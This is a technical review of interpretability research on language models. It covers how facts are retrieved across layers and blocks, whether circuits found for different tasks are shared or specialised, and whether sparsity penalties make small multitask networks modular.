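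Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that each fact needs in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 prompts per model. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer after which the model could stop processing the name and still answer "German". They then skipped as many layers before that point as they could without losing the answer, inserting activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates in each skipped layer. Finally, they repeated the search without requiring the model to stop processing the name so early.

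| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts therefore needed several layers, and most had a second set of layers that could do the same work. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing, because an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there.

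The results are better evidence about how the models compute an answer than about where they store facts. A layer on the path may retrieve part of the answer, or it may only convert the name into a form that another layer can use. Each step was also a whole layer, including both attention and the MLP block, so the experiment cannot show which of the two holds the fact. It is also unclear whether the models ever use the alternative paths without an intervention.

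### How many facts a given number of weights can hold

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, approached the question from theory. Their simplest memory is a single matrix. Each input x has a random vector e_x of length one and dimension d, and each output y has a similar vector u_y. To store the rule that x leads to f(x), add up one product for every pair:

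W = Σ_x u_f(x) e_xᵀ

We read the memory by multiplying W by e_x and choosing the output whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. The right answer scores about 1. Every other stored pair adds interference, because random vectors overlap slightly. Two input vectors typically overlap by about 1/√d, as do two output vectors, so each pair adds about 1/d, with a random sign. Over N pairs, the interference grows to about √N/d.

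If no two inputs share an output, the memory therefore works until N approaches d², ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, the interference is about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. If the input vectors had to be at right angles, the matrix could store only 1,000 pairs. Storing more pairs by letting the vectors overlap is superposition applied to facts. Since W has d² entries, the number of pairs it can store is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Nichani and colleagues prove a similar result for an MLP block with m neurons, which has 2md parameters and can store roughly md pairs.

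They then considered a one-layer transformer that must answer questions such as "the capital of France". The prompt contains a subject and a relation, hidden among irrelevant tokens. With S subjects and R relations, the model has to learn S × R facts. They prove that it can do so in two ways:

- **In the heads.** The QK circuits find the two relevant tokens. The OV circuits turn "France" into a sum of everything the model knows about France, such as Paris, the euro and French, and turn "capital" into a sum of all capitals. "Paris" is the only answer in both sums, so it scores about 2 and the others score about 1 or less.
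- **In the MLP block.** The heads only copy "France" and "capital" into one position, and the MLP block maps the combination to "Paris".

Each method needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts. For the heads, this holds when there are at least as many relations as possible answers per relation. The heads and the MLP block can replace each other because both contain matrices that can work as associative memories, but even the second method needs enough attention parameters to find the relevant tokens.

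Experiments with small trained models were consistent with this. The number of facts the models could learn grew in proportion to their total number of parameters, for many different ways of dividing those parameters between heads and MLP blocks. On a set of 1,024 facts, models with fewer MLP parameters stayed close to perfect accuracy if they had more attention parameters.

No other method can do much better, because the weights must contain enough information to specify the answers. If each of the 1,024 facts has eight equally likely answers, the weights must hold at least 3 bits per fact, or 3,072 bits in all. This minimum applies to the whole model, however the bits are divided between heads and MLP blocks.

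The theory therefore doesn't determine which block stores a fact. It suggests that MLP blocks might hold more facts than heads in a typical transformer because they have about twice as many parameters, rather than because they are better suited to storing them. Nichani and colleagues also found that, during training, a simplified model first learns only the relation. When asked for the capital of France, it outputs the capital of a random country. But that model has no MLP block, so the result doesn't show how training would divide facts between heads and MLP blocks. They leave open whether larger models use such memories, and in which matrices.

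Garcia and colleagues extended the theory to MLP blocks that have to work behind real attention layers. Attention never isolates the subject perfectly, so the right answer needs a safe lead over its competitors. For random vectors, they constructed a block that stores F facts with a lead of at least

1 − c √(F log F / (md))

for some constant c. This has the same form as the argument above, with a signal of 1 reduced by interference. They could also replace a transformer's entire MLP block with one that stored new facts, which changed the intended facts with almost no side effects. An MLP block can therefore act as a replaceable module for facts if someone builds it for that purpose. Whether gradient descent produces such blocks in language models is a separate question.

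### Where newer models keep their facts

If the architecture allows either arrangement, different models may use different ones. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts for each. In most GPT and Llama models, causal tracing pointed to early MLP blocks, as it had in 2022. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers also had large effects, and in some of them the largest.

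Two follow-up tests gave different results. In the first, the researchers restored the stream but kept either the attention layer or the MLP block at its noisy values, in the layers where the effects were most concentrated. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, keeping the MLP blocks noisy removed 84% of the effect, while keeping the attention layers noisy removed only 8%. The results for Llama 3.2 1B were similar (89% and 11%).

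In the other test, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive attention layers or MLP blocks to zero at the subject's last token, then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention layers now lowered this count substantially in most Qwen models. They trust this test more because information can bypass a single attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in attention.

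The harm could also arise because "Space" and "Needle" are separate tokens, which early heads have to combine before any block can recognise the landmark. Removing those heads would then prevent recall even if MLP blocks stored every fact. The diffusion model mentioned above seems to work this way. Its first attention layer alone had an effect of 0.24 and MLP blocks 1 to 8 alone had an effect of 0.78, but together they reached 0.94. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* interprets this as retrieval by MLP blocks that depends on what the first attention layer writes.

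Other recent tests also point mainly, but not only, to MLP blocks. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) traced facts in models that take spoken input. MLP blocks in the middle layers of the language model had the largest effects, while attention had smaller, more widespread effects. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) ablated spans of layers and measured how much more this affected factual words than function words such as "the". The difference was 9.85 for MLP blocks, 7.06 for attention layers, and 9.82 for both together. If MLP blocks and attention layers could replace each other, removing both should do more harm than removing either alone. The result fits better with heads supplying what the MLP blocks need to retrieve the fact. It could also mean that removing the MLP blocks had already done as much damage as the measure can register.

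## Whether each task has blocks of its own

Each case so far concerns one behaviour, such as repeating a pattern, picking a name or recalling a fact. The blocks that matter for one behaviour may matter just as much for others, so researchers have to compare several tasks in the same model before calling those blocks specialised.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks. They used five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, picking the right name in sentences like those of Wang and colleagues, finding an object's colour in a short passage, and answering easy and hard school science questions. The colour task and both sets of science questions were multiple-choice.

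### Scoring every block at once

Qwen3 4B has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, so patching each of them on 1,000 examples would take more than a million runs per task. Attribution methods estimate the effect of patching instead. For a block with output a on the original prompt and a′ on an altered one, the estimate is

score = (a′ − a) · g

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the log-probability of the right answer changes with each number in the output. If patching would change a two-number output by (0.2, −0.1), and the rates are −3 and 1, the score is −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7. Two forward runs and one backward pass give the scores of all blocks.

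This estimate treats a curve as a straight line, so it fails where the curve is flat. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, a small change in a block's output barely affects the log-probability, so the gradient is close to zero even if replacing the whole output would reverse the answer. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts' embeddings.

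Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same product but computes the gradient with a simplified backward pass, which treats attention patterns and normalisation divisors as constants. It therefore omits any effect a block has by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the name-picking circuit work mainly this way, so RelP probably underestimates the importance of heads like them.

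### Four measurements on a small example

For each example, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these selections. Li and Subramani also tried other cut-offs, but the results below use 10% and one half unless stated otherwise.

Suppose four addition problems give the following selections, where M stands for an MLP block and H for a head.

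| Problem | Selected units |
|---|---|
| 1 | M1, M2, H1 |
| 2 | M1, M2, H1 |
| 3 | M1, M2, H2 |
| 4 | M1, M3, H1 |

M1, M2 and H1 each appear at least three times, so they form the addition circuit. Reuse measures consistency as the average share of each selection that belongs to the task's circuit. Here the shares are 3/3, 3/3, 2/3 and 2/3, which average to 83%.

Necessity compares ablating the circuit with ablating the same number and kinds of units chosen at random from outside it:

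necessity = (accuracy without random units − accuracy without circuit) / accuracy of intact model

If the model gets 90% of additions right when intact, 65% without the random units and 20% without the circuit, necessity is (65 − 20) / 90 = 0.5.

The specificity gap shows whether the damage depends on whose circuit the experimenter removes:

gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating other tasks' circuits

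Suppose the only other task is name-picking, whose circuit is M1, M2 and H3, and ablating that circuit lowers accuracy on addition to 25%. The two drops are 70 and 65 points, so the gap is 5 points.

The last measure, Jaccard overlap, divides the number of units that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The addition and name-picking circuits contain four different units between them and share two, M1 and M2, so their overlap is 0.5. In this example, the addition circuit is consistent and necessary but barely specific.

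### Blocks recur, but for every task

The real circuits of heads and MLP blocks looked much like this example, while circuits of single MLP neurons showed the opposite pattern.

| Units and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
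| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

When circuits were made of whole blocks, ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the task's own. For RelP, this is an average over models that differed. The gap between the two ablations was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. RelP's block circuits also had low necessity, meaning that ablating them did little more harm than ablating random blocks.

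These experiments set outputs to zero, which can put a model into states that never occur in normal use. When Li and Subramani replaced the outputs with averages, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. The contrast between blocks and neurons therefore doesn't depend on zero ablation.

The size of the gap depends partly on how much of the model each ablation removes. Gemma 2 2B has 234 blocks, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A 10% selection contains 24 blocks, and most of those EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the same 26 MLP blocks must share at least 18 of them, whatever the tasks are. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contained all 28 MLP blocks. A model without most of its MLP blocks is unlikely to do any task well, and if both ablations reduce accuracy to almost nothing, the gap between them must be small.

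When the selections contained only 1% of the blocks, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models, but from 5% upwards the gaps were mostly close to zero. The results therefore show that large sets of important blocks are not specific to individual tasks, though they don't rule out a few specialised blocks within those sets.

The choice of tasks may also increase the overlap. For the three multiple-choice tasks, the altered prompt contained the same answers in a different order. The method therefore picked out blocks that help choose the right letter, and it could miss blocks that retrieve the same scientific fact in both runs. The circuits for the easy and hard science questions overlapped most, but even those for addition and science questions shared many blocks.

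### What all six circuits share

In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 blocks: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is often a sign that a head is idle. Another attended to whatever the task was about. On average, it put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the truth values in logical expressions, and 47% on the names in name-picking sentences. The third divided its attention between the start marker and the prompt, including the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Li and Subramani did not examine what the 14 MLP blocks do.

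They also tested whether the blocks that two circuits do not share are specialised. They kept only blocks selected for every example, compared the circuits in pairs, and ablated the shared and unshared blocks separately. For every task except addition, the shared blocks mattered most. Ablating blocks found in only one task's circuit generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task, and for three tasks these blocks had low necessity.

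Addition was the exception, as ablating the blocks exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. One possible reason is that addition used more of the MLP blocks than the other tasks, so its exclusive set could include MLP blocks that the others needed less. This result is the study's best evidence for specialised blocks, but it concerns sets of blocks rather than single ones. It is also only half of a double dissociation, because no other task had an exclusive set whose ablation harmed that task and spared addition.

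### Two methods disagree about the same task

EAP-IG and RelP often selected different blocks for the same task, and their circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average. EAP-IG's own circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. An EAP-IG circuit for addition therefore tends to resemble an EAP-IG circuit for name-picking more than it resembles a RelP circuit for addition.

Part of the overlap between tasks comes from the method used to find the circuits. EAP-IG tended to select MLP blocks, especially in the Gemma models, which makes its circuits for different tasks look alike. With both methods, blocks were much less specific to a task than neurons, so that conclusion is safer than any claim about which blocks make up "the addition circuit".

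Bayat Makou and colleagues give another reason for caution. On their copying task, they compared EAP-IG with a slower search that removes one connection at a time and checks the result. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the slower search found circuits that kept 79 to 99% of the model's accuracy. EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2 to 15%, possibly because EAP-IG scores each connection separately and so can select connections that don't form a working path. This result is about connections, so it doesn't directly show that EAP-IG ranks whole blocks badly.

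### Neurons separate tasks but change between examples

The five models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many as they have blocks. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit usually harmed performance on that task far more than ablating another task's circuit did. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit contained about 850 neurons and shared 25 of them, on average, with another task's circuit. Only the neuron circuits for the two sets of science questions overlapped much.

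These circuits contained only the few neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples. They left out about 96% of the neurons selected for a typical example. Ablating the recurring neurons did not change accuracy on name-picking. Neuron circuits can therefore identify parts that distinguish tasks without describing everything the model does on a given example.

Neurons might be the wrong small unit, since a feature need not line up with any one of them. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and addition accounted for most of the difference. The specificity gap, measured here as a share of each task's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. Features did have the advantage of smaller circuits, which averaged 226 features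 compared with 2,242 neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a more favourable conclusion about neurons. They found that MLP neurons can describe a computation as sparsely as autoencoder features can, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. When the model had to name the capital of a given city's state, small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

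Results on the name-picking task may explain why small units vary so much between examples. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that recurred across the task's sentences, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they ablated the highest-scoring features for each sentence, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. However, the second test removed at least a thousand features per sentence, so some of the additional damage may be due to the larger number of features removed.

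High reuse doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a task either. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through its training on about four trillion tokens, with a stricter definition that required a block to appear in 95% of examples. Reuse was highest, at 44 to 67%, during the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still close to chance on most of the tasks, and then declined. The blocks that recurred early therefore probably matter for processing any text.

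### One task may contain several mechanisms

Consistency also depends on what researchers count as one task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two tasks and searched for a single circuit. One task was addition, and in the other the model had to identify the object in a given box after reading a list of objects and boxes. The researchers measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with the whole circuit ablated.

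| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the mixed circuit worked on both tasks, although neither separate circuit worked on the other's task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had combined two mechanisms, and the faithfulness scores did not show this.

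Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and seven in neither. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

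A failed transfer doesn't always mean a model uses a different mechanism. The circuit for a simple variant may leave out blocks that a harder variant also needs, which would explain many of the one-way transfers. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

### GPT-2 reuses its name-picking heads for colours

Earlier researchers often took overlap between circuits as a sign that two tasks share an algorithm. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared name-picking with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium. Each coloured-objects prompt gave one solved example, then described objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of the pencil. The researchers used path patching to trace both circuits, but traced only the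 connections between attention heads.

Together the two circuits contained 32 heads and shared 25 of them (78%). GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of this size would share only about two. In both tasks, the same kinds of heads detected a repeated word and copied the answer. Between these steps, the name-picking task used three S-inhibition heads, which steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. The colour task instead used three other heads, which collect information about the question and steer the copying heads towards the right colour.

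The overlap alone doesn't show that the shared heads do the same job in both tasks, but an intervention provides better evidence. On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active but didn't single out the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: the three S-inhibition heads and one that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

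Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the intervention used the researchers' knowledge of which answers were wrong. Changing the fourth head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, simply by lowering the logits of the wrong answers. Changing only the S-inhibition heads was more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed more to the right answer, as expected from the name-picking circuit. This suggests that the S-inhibition and copying heads form a reusable mechanism for choosing between options.

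Li and Subramani object that blocks may be shared because every task needs them. Merullo and colleagues had partly answered this by comparing the name-picking circuit with a circuit in GPT-2 small for producing a year later than a given one. The two shared almost no heads or steps. That comparison involves a smaller model and only one other task, so it doesn't show how specific the 25 heads are. A more direct test would be to ablate those heads in GPT-2 Medium and measure performance on several unrelated tasks. But the 78% figure counts only heads, so the MLP blocks that dominate Li and Subramani's circuits can't explain it.

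### Combining circuits for editing strings

If circuits are modules, we might be able to combine two of them to do a third task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this in a 58-million-parameter transformer they had trained to edit strings. Its ten operations included copying a string, reversing it, repeating it, and "echo", which adds a second copy of the last symbol.

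For each operation, they learned a mask over the individual numbers that heads and MLP blocks write to the residual stream. Mask values could lie between 0 and 1 during training, and they gradually pushed each value towards 0 or 1. A penalty on the total of the mask values kept the circuits small. The finished circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the numbers, and they replaced the rest with averages.

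Most pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing, for swapping the first and last symbols, and for moving the first symbol to the end overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42. Two random selections of their size would have an overlap of about 0.09. Sharing parts didn't make the circuits interchangeable, since the circuit for reversing was right only 1% of the time on swapping.

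Mondorf and colleagues then combined circuits by keeping every number that belonged to either one. The circuit for repeating solved 6% of echo problems and the circuit for reversing solved none, but together they solved 78%. However, accuracy fell from 86% to 69% on repeating and from 96% to 10% on reversing.

Modules with clean boundaries should keep their abilities when an experimenter adds another module, so the large loss on reversing suggests that these circuits interfere with each other. The outcome also depends on which circuit supplies the averages for the numbers outside both circuits. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the combination may move the model's activations into a region where it already performs echo, rather than compose two functions. They claim evidence only of "some degree of modularity", which is reasonable.

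### Grammar and reasoning

Neuroscientists have argued that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions used for reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a similar division in five models with two to eight billion parameters. They used five tasks about linguistic form, including matching verbs to subjects and making plurals of invented words, and five about reasoning and knowledge, including name-picking, coloured objects and capital cities.

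They used EAP-IG to score connections between blocks, then added connections to each task's circuit until it recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. If the model has a single language network, the circuits for linguistic form should overlap heavily with each other and little with those for reasoning and knowledge. The median overlap was 0.15 among the form tasks, 0.11 among the reasoning and knowledge tasks, and 0.11 between the two groups.

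This looks very different from the overlap of 0.56 between Li and Subramani's block circuits. Counting connections rather than blocks explains part of the difference, because two tasks can use the same block but connect it to different blocks. Circuit size also matters, because Hanna and colleagues let it vary. A circuit with 0.71% of the connections and one with 3% could have an overlap of at most 0.24, even if the larger contained all of the smaller. But these two factors may not explain the whole difference, since most of Hanna and colleagues' circuits still overlapped little when they selected whole blocks.

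However, every circuit included all the MLP blocks. Most of the connections shared by all the circuits ran from one MLP block to another, at every depth of the models. Removing this "MLP backbone" cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

A clearer division appeared when Hanna and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. A circuit typically recovered 11 to 14% of the model's performance on another task in the same group, compared with 1 to 5% on a task in a different group. In a cluster analysis, the tasks about linguistic form grouped together. The division was stronger for circuits made of whole blocks or single neurons. Performance may reveal more than overlap because it gives important parts more weight, while overlap counts every part equally. But recovering 11% of performance is far from sharing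 one circuit, so these results are better evidence that the circuits within a group are partly similar than that they form a language module.

### General-purpose machinery or coarse units

Circuits may overlap because different tasks need the same operations, such as finding the relevant words or copying an answer. Or they may overlap because each block contains many unrelated mechanisms, and ablating the block removes all of them even if each task uses only one.

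The coloured-objects experiment is the best evidence for shared operations, because the copying heads responded to the intervention as expected from their role in name-picking. The head in Llama-3.2-3B that attended to digits, truth values and names also looks general-purpose, although its attention doesn't show what it does with the information. The MLP backbone is weaker evidence because it shows that all the tasks use the same blocks, but not that the blocks do the same thing for each task.

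The neuron results suggest that whole blocks are too coarse a unit, at least for MLPs. Two tasks can depend on the same block but on mostly different neurons inside it, so ablating the whole block hides a difference that ablating neurons reveals. Low overlap isn't enough to establish this, as Bayat Makou and colleagues showed with their interchangeable copying circuits. Li and Subramani's ablations provide the causal evidence needed, because they harmed one task much more than the others.

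Even so, different neurons may perform the same kind of operation. In the key-value account of MLP blocks, a block that retrieves facts about landmarks and about animals would use different neurons for the two subjects. The block as a whole would then be general-purpose, even though its neurons were specific to tasks. To choose between the explanations, researchers would need to find out what the shared MLP blocks compute, as Merullo and colleagues did for some of the shared heads.

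Li and Subramani warn that editing a weight matrix to change one behaviour may affect others that depend on the same matrix. The risk is greatest for interventions that remove or rewrite a whole block. ROME makes a narrower change, so its edits can be fairly specific even in a block that many tasks use.

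## When training on several tasks produces modules

Training an ordinary language model doesn't require different tasks to use different parts of the network. In smaller networks, researchers can change one training condition at a time and see whether separate modules appear. Most of these networks are plain MLPs or recurrent networks with no attention heads, so a module here is a set of neurons, weights or directions instead of a block.

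### Clusters in the weights of pruned networks

An early approach used only a network's weights. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of that connection. A network is modular in this sense if it divides into clusters with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them.

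Their measure, the n-cut, adds up the share of each cluster's connection weight that leads outside it:

n-cut = Σ_i (weight leaving cluster i) / (total weight at the neurons of cluster i)

A connection inside a cluster counts twice in the total, once for each end. Suppose there are two pairs of neurons, with a weight of 4 within each pair and a single weight of 1 joining the pairs. The total for each pair is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, so the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's total weight that leaves it, here 11%. If the joining weight were 4, the share would be 33%.

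Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers to classify small images, pruned 90% of the weights, and split each network into four clusters. Since any sparse network may have some clusters by chance, they compared each network with 320 copies of it with the weights shuffled within each layer. The table gives the number of networks, out of ten, that were more clustered than all their shuffled copies, with and without dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training).

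| Images | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7 | 10 |
| Clothing | 10 | 10 |
| Photographs | 1 | 9 |

The differences were small even where they were consistent. In the clothing networks trained without dropout, on average 47% of a cluster's connection weight led outside the cluster, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. In those trained with dropout, the average was 43%. Filan and colleagues describe the trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

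They also trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. Networks given too many images to learn were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. When there were few enough images to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clustered than their shuffled copies, to about the same degree as the clothing networks. So the clusters seem to come from learning something, not from gradient descent itself. But random labels contain no subtasks, so a cluster in the weights need not correspond to a subtask.

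Switching off some clusters within a layer lowered accuracy more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The test measured only overall accuracy, so it couldn't show what any cluster did. The team later replaced the paper with two others on the same subject.

### Two copies of addition

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber defined modules by their function. They froze a trained network and learned a mask over its individual weights for each function. They looked for specialisation, meaning that different functions use different weights, and reuse, meaning that a function needed in two places uses the same weights in both. Mondorf and colleagues later used a similar method for string editing, but did not mask individual weights.

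One test of specialisation used networks trained to add or multiply two numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks that picked out the weights for each operation overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. When only the weights for one operation were left, an MLP tended to perform that operation even if the input specified the other. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

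To test reuse, they trained networks to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. They then removed all the weights that one of the sums needed.

| Weights removed | MLP, a + b | MLP, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a nearly perfect double dissociation, but the networks had learned addition twice, once in each part. A double dissociation therefore shows that two tasks depend on separate parts, but not that they need different computations.

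Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends mainly on whether two tasks have the same inputs and outputs, and much less on how similar the tasks are. They suggest that routing makes sharing difficult. To use one adder for both sums, a network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send the results to different places, using ordinary weights for this as well as for the arithmetic. Attention heads are built to move information, which may be why GPT-2 Medium could use the same copying heads for names and colours.

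Still, a transformer showed a similar lack of reuse on another task, translating commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained it on all combinations of commands, then learned a mask over its weights using a subset that left some combinations out. The masked network did much worse on the missing combinations, although they followed the same rules. The transformer had apparently learned some weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule, and an LSTM gave the same result.

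### Five arithmetic rules under a sparsity penalty

Neither of these studies varied how strongly training discouraged unnecessary connections. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, did so in an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The input is two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b. The output has a separate group of seven neurons for each of five rules: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), keeping only the last seven bits. Training minimises

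average error on the five rules + λ × (sum over weight matrices of the mean |w|)

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

To assign weights to rules, they set one weight at a time to zero and measured the average squared change in each rule's output, relative to that output's usual size. For each rule, they selected the top quarter of the weights in each matrix, leaving out any with almost no effect. The same weight could be selected for several rules. If p_1 to p_5 are the shares of a weight's importance that belong to each rule, its specialisation is

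z = (Σ_r p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight's score, z, is 1 if the weight matters for only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. A matrix's score, M, is the average of z over its selected weights, with important weights counting more.

Without a penalty, the median M at the end of training was 0.28 for the weights into the first hidden layer, 0.38 for the second and 0.28 for the third. A weak penalty raised the median for the third layer to 0.48, and a penalty five times as strong raised it to 0.88. A weight would score 0.88 if about 95% of its importance were for one rule and 5% for another. Doubling the stronger penalty made no difference. The weights into the first layer remained comparatively shared between rules at every penalty strength.

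The separation also developed gradually. Under the penalty that produced 0.88, the score had been 0.52 after a fifth of the training.

When Shi, Ouyang and Qian penalised squared weights instead of absolute values, the rules used larger subnetworks and the later layers were less specialised. One weight of 1 and two weights of 0.5 have the same total absolute value, but the sum of squares is 1 for the single weight and 0.5 for the pair. A squared penalty therefore favours spreading work over more connections. It also barely pushes small weights down, so few reach zero. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, which acts much like a squared penalty, so they lack the absolute-value penalty that separated the rules best in this study.

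Part of the rise in M could come from sparsity alone, because rules that need fewer weights overlap less by chance. M would be about 0.51 if each rule used a random quarter of the weights, all equally important, and about 0.98 if each used a random 1%. In the sparsest networks, the subnetwork for a(a + b) contained only about 1% of the weights. However, the penalty also applied to the first layer, whose weights stayed shared, so the penalty doesn't automatically produce a high score.

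The researchers got better evidence by keeping only one rule's weights, setting all the others to zero, and testing what the remaining subnetwork could do. Under the stronger penalty, the subnetwork was almost as accurate as the full network on its own rule, and less accurate on the other rules. Accuracy here is the share of individual bits that are correct, so a subnetwork that only guesses still gets about half of them right. If the full network gets 78% of the bits right, guessing achieves about 64% of the full network's accuracy. A drop on another rule that looks moderate may therefore mean that the subnetwork can hardly perform that rule.

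The main limitation is that every rule has its own output neurons. If the penalty leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected only to the outputs for a + b, every weight leading into that neuron serves only addition. Specialisation can spread backwards from the outputs in this way, while the first layer reads inputs that all the rules need. This is consistent with Csordás and colleagues' results. In their network for adding and multiplying, both operations used the same output neurons, and the output layer was one of the most shared. Late layers may therefore specialise because the outputs are separate, and not as a general effect of depth.

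Shi, Ouyang and Qian also connected subnetworks without retraining them. They fed a and the addition subnetwork's output into the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b). Under the two strongest penalties, this combination was at least as accurate as the full network was on that rule. This shows that a subnetwork can still work on input from another subnetwork. It is weaker evidence that the original network is modular, because one could also run the full network twice, taking the sum from the first run and the product from the second. The full network had also learned a(a + b) as a separate rule, so the experiment doesn't show that it combined the simpler rules by itself.

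The researchers found similarly selective subnetworks in a tiny transformer with two attention layers. But they again selected individual weights, and did not test whether any rule had its own attention head or MLP block.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used a different kind of sparsity penalty. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and penalised long connections more than short ones. During training, they also periodically swapped neurons within a layer when this reduced the total penalty. The penalty produced separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement in small MLPs that controlled an agent moving through a grid. As in the arithmetic networks, the later layers separated first. The agents became moderately less successful as the penalty increased.

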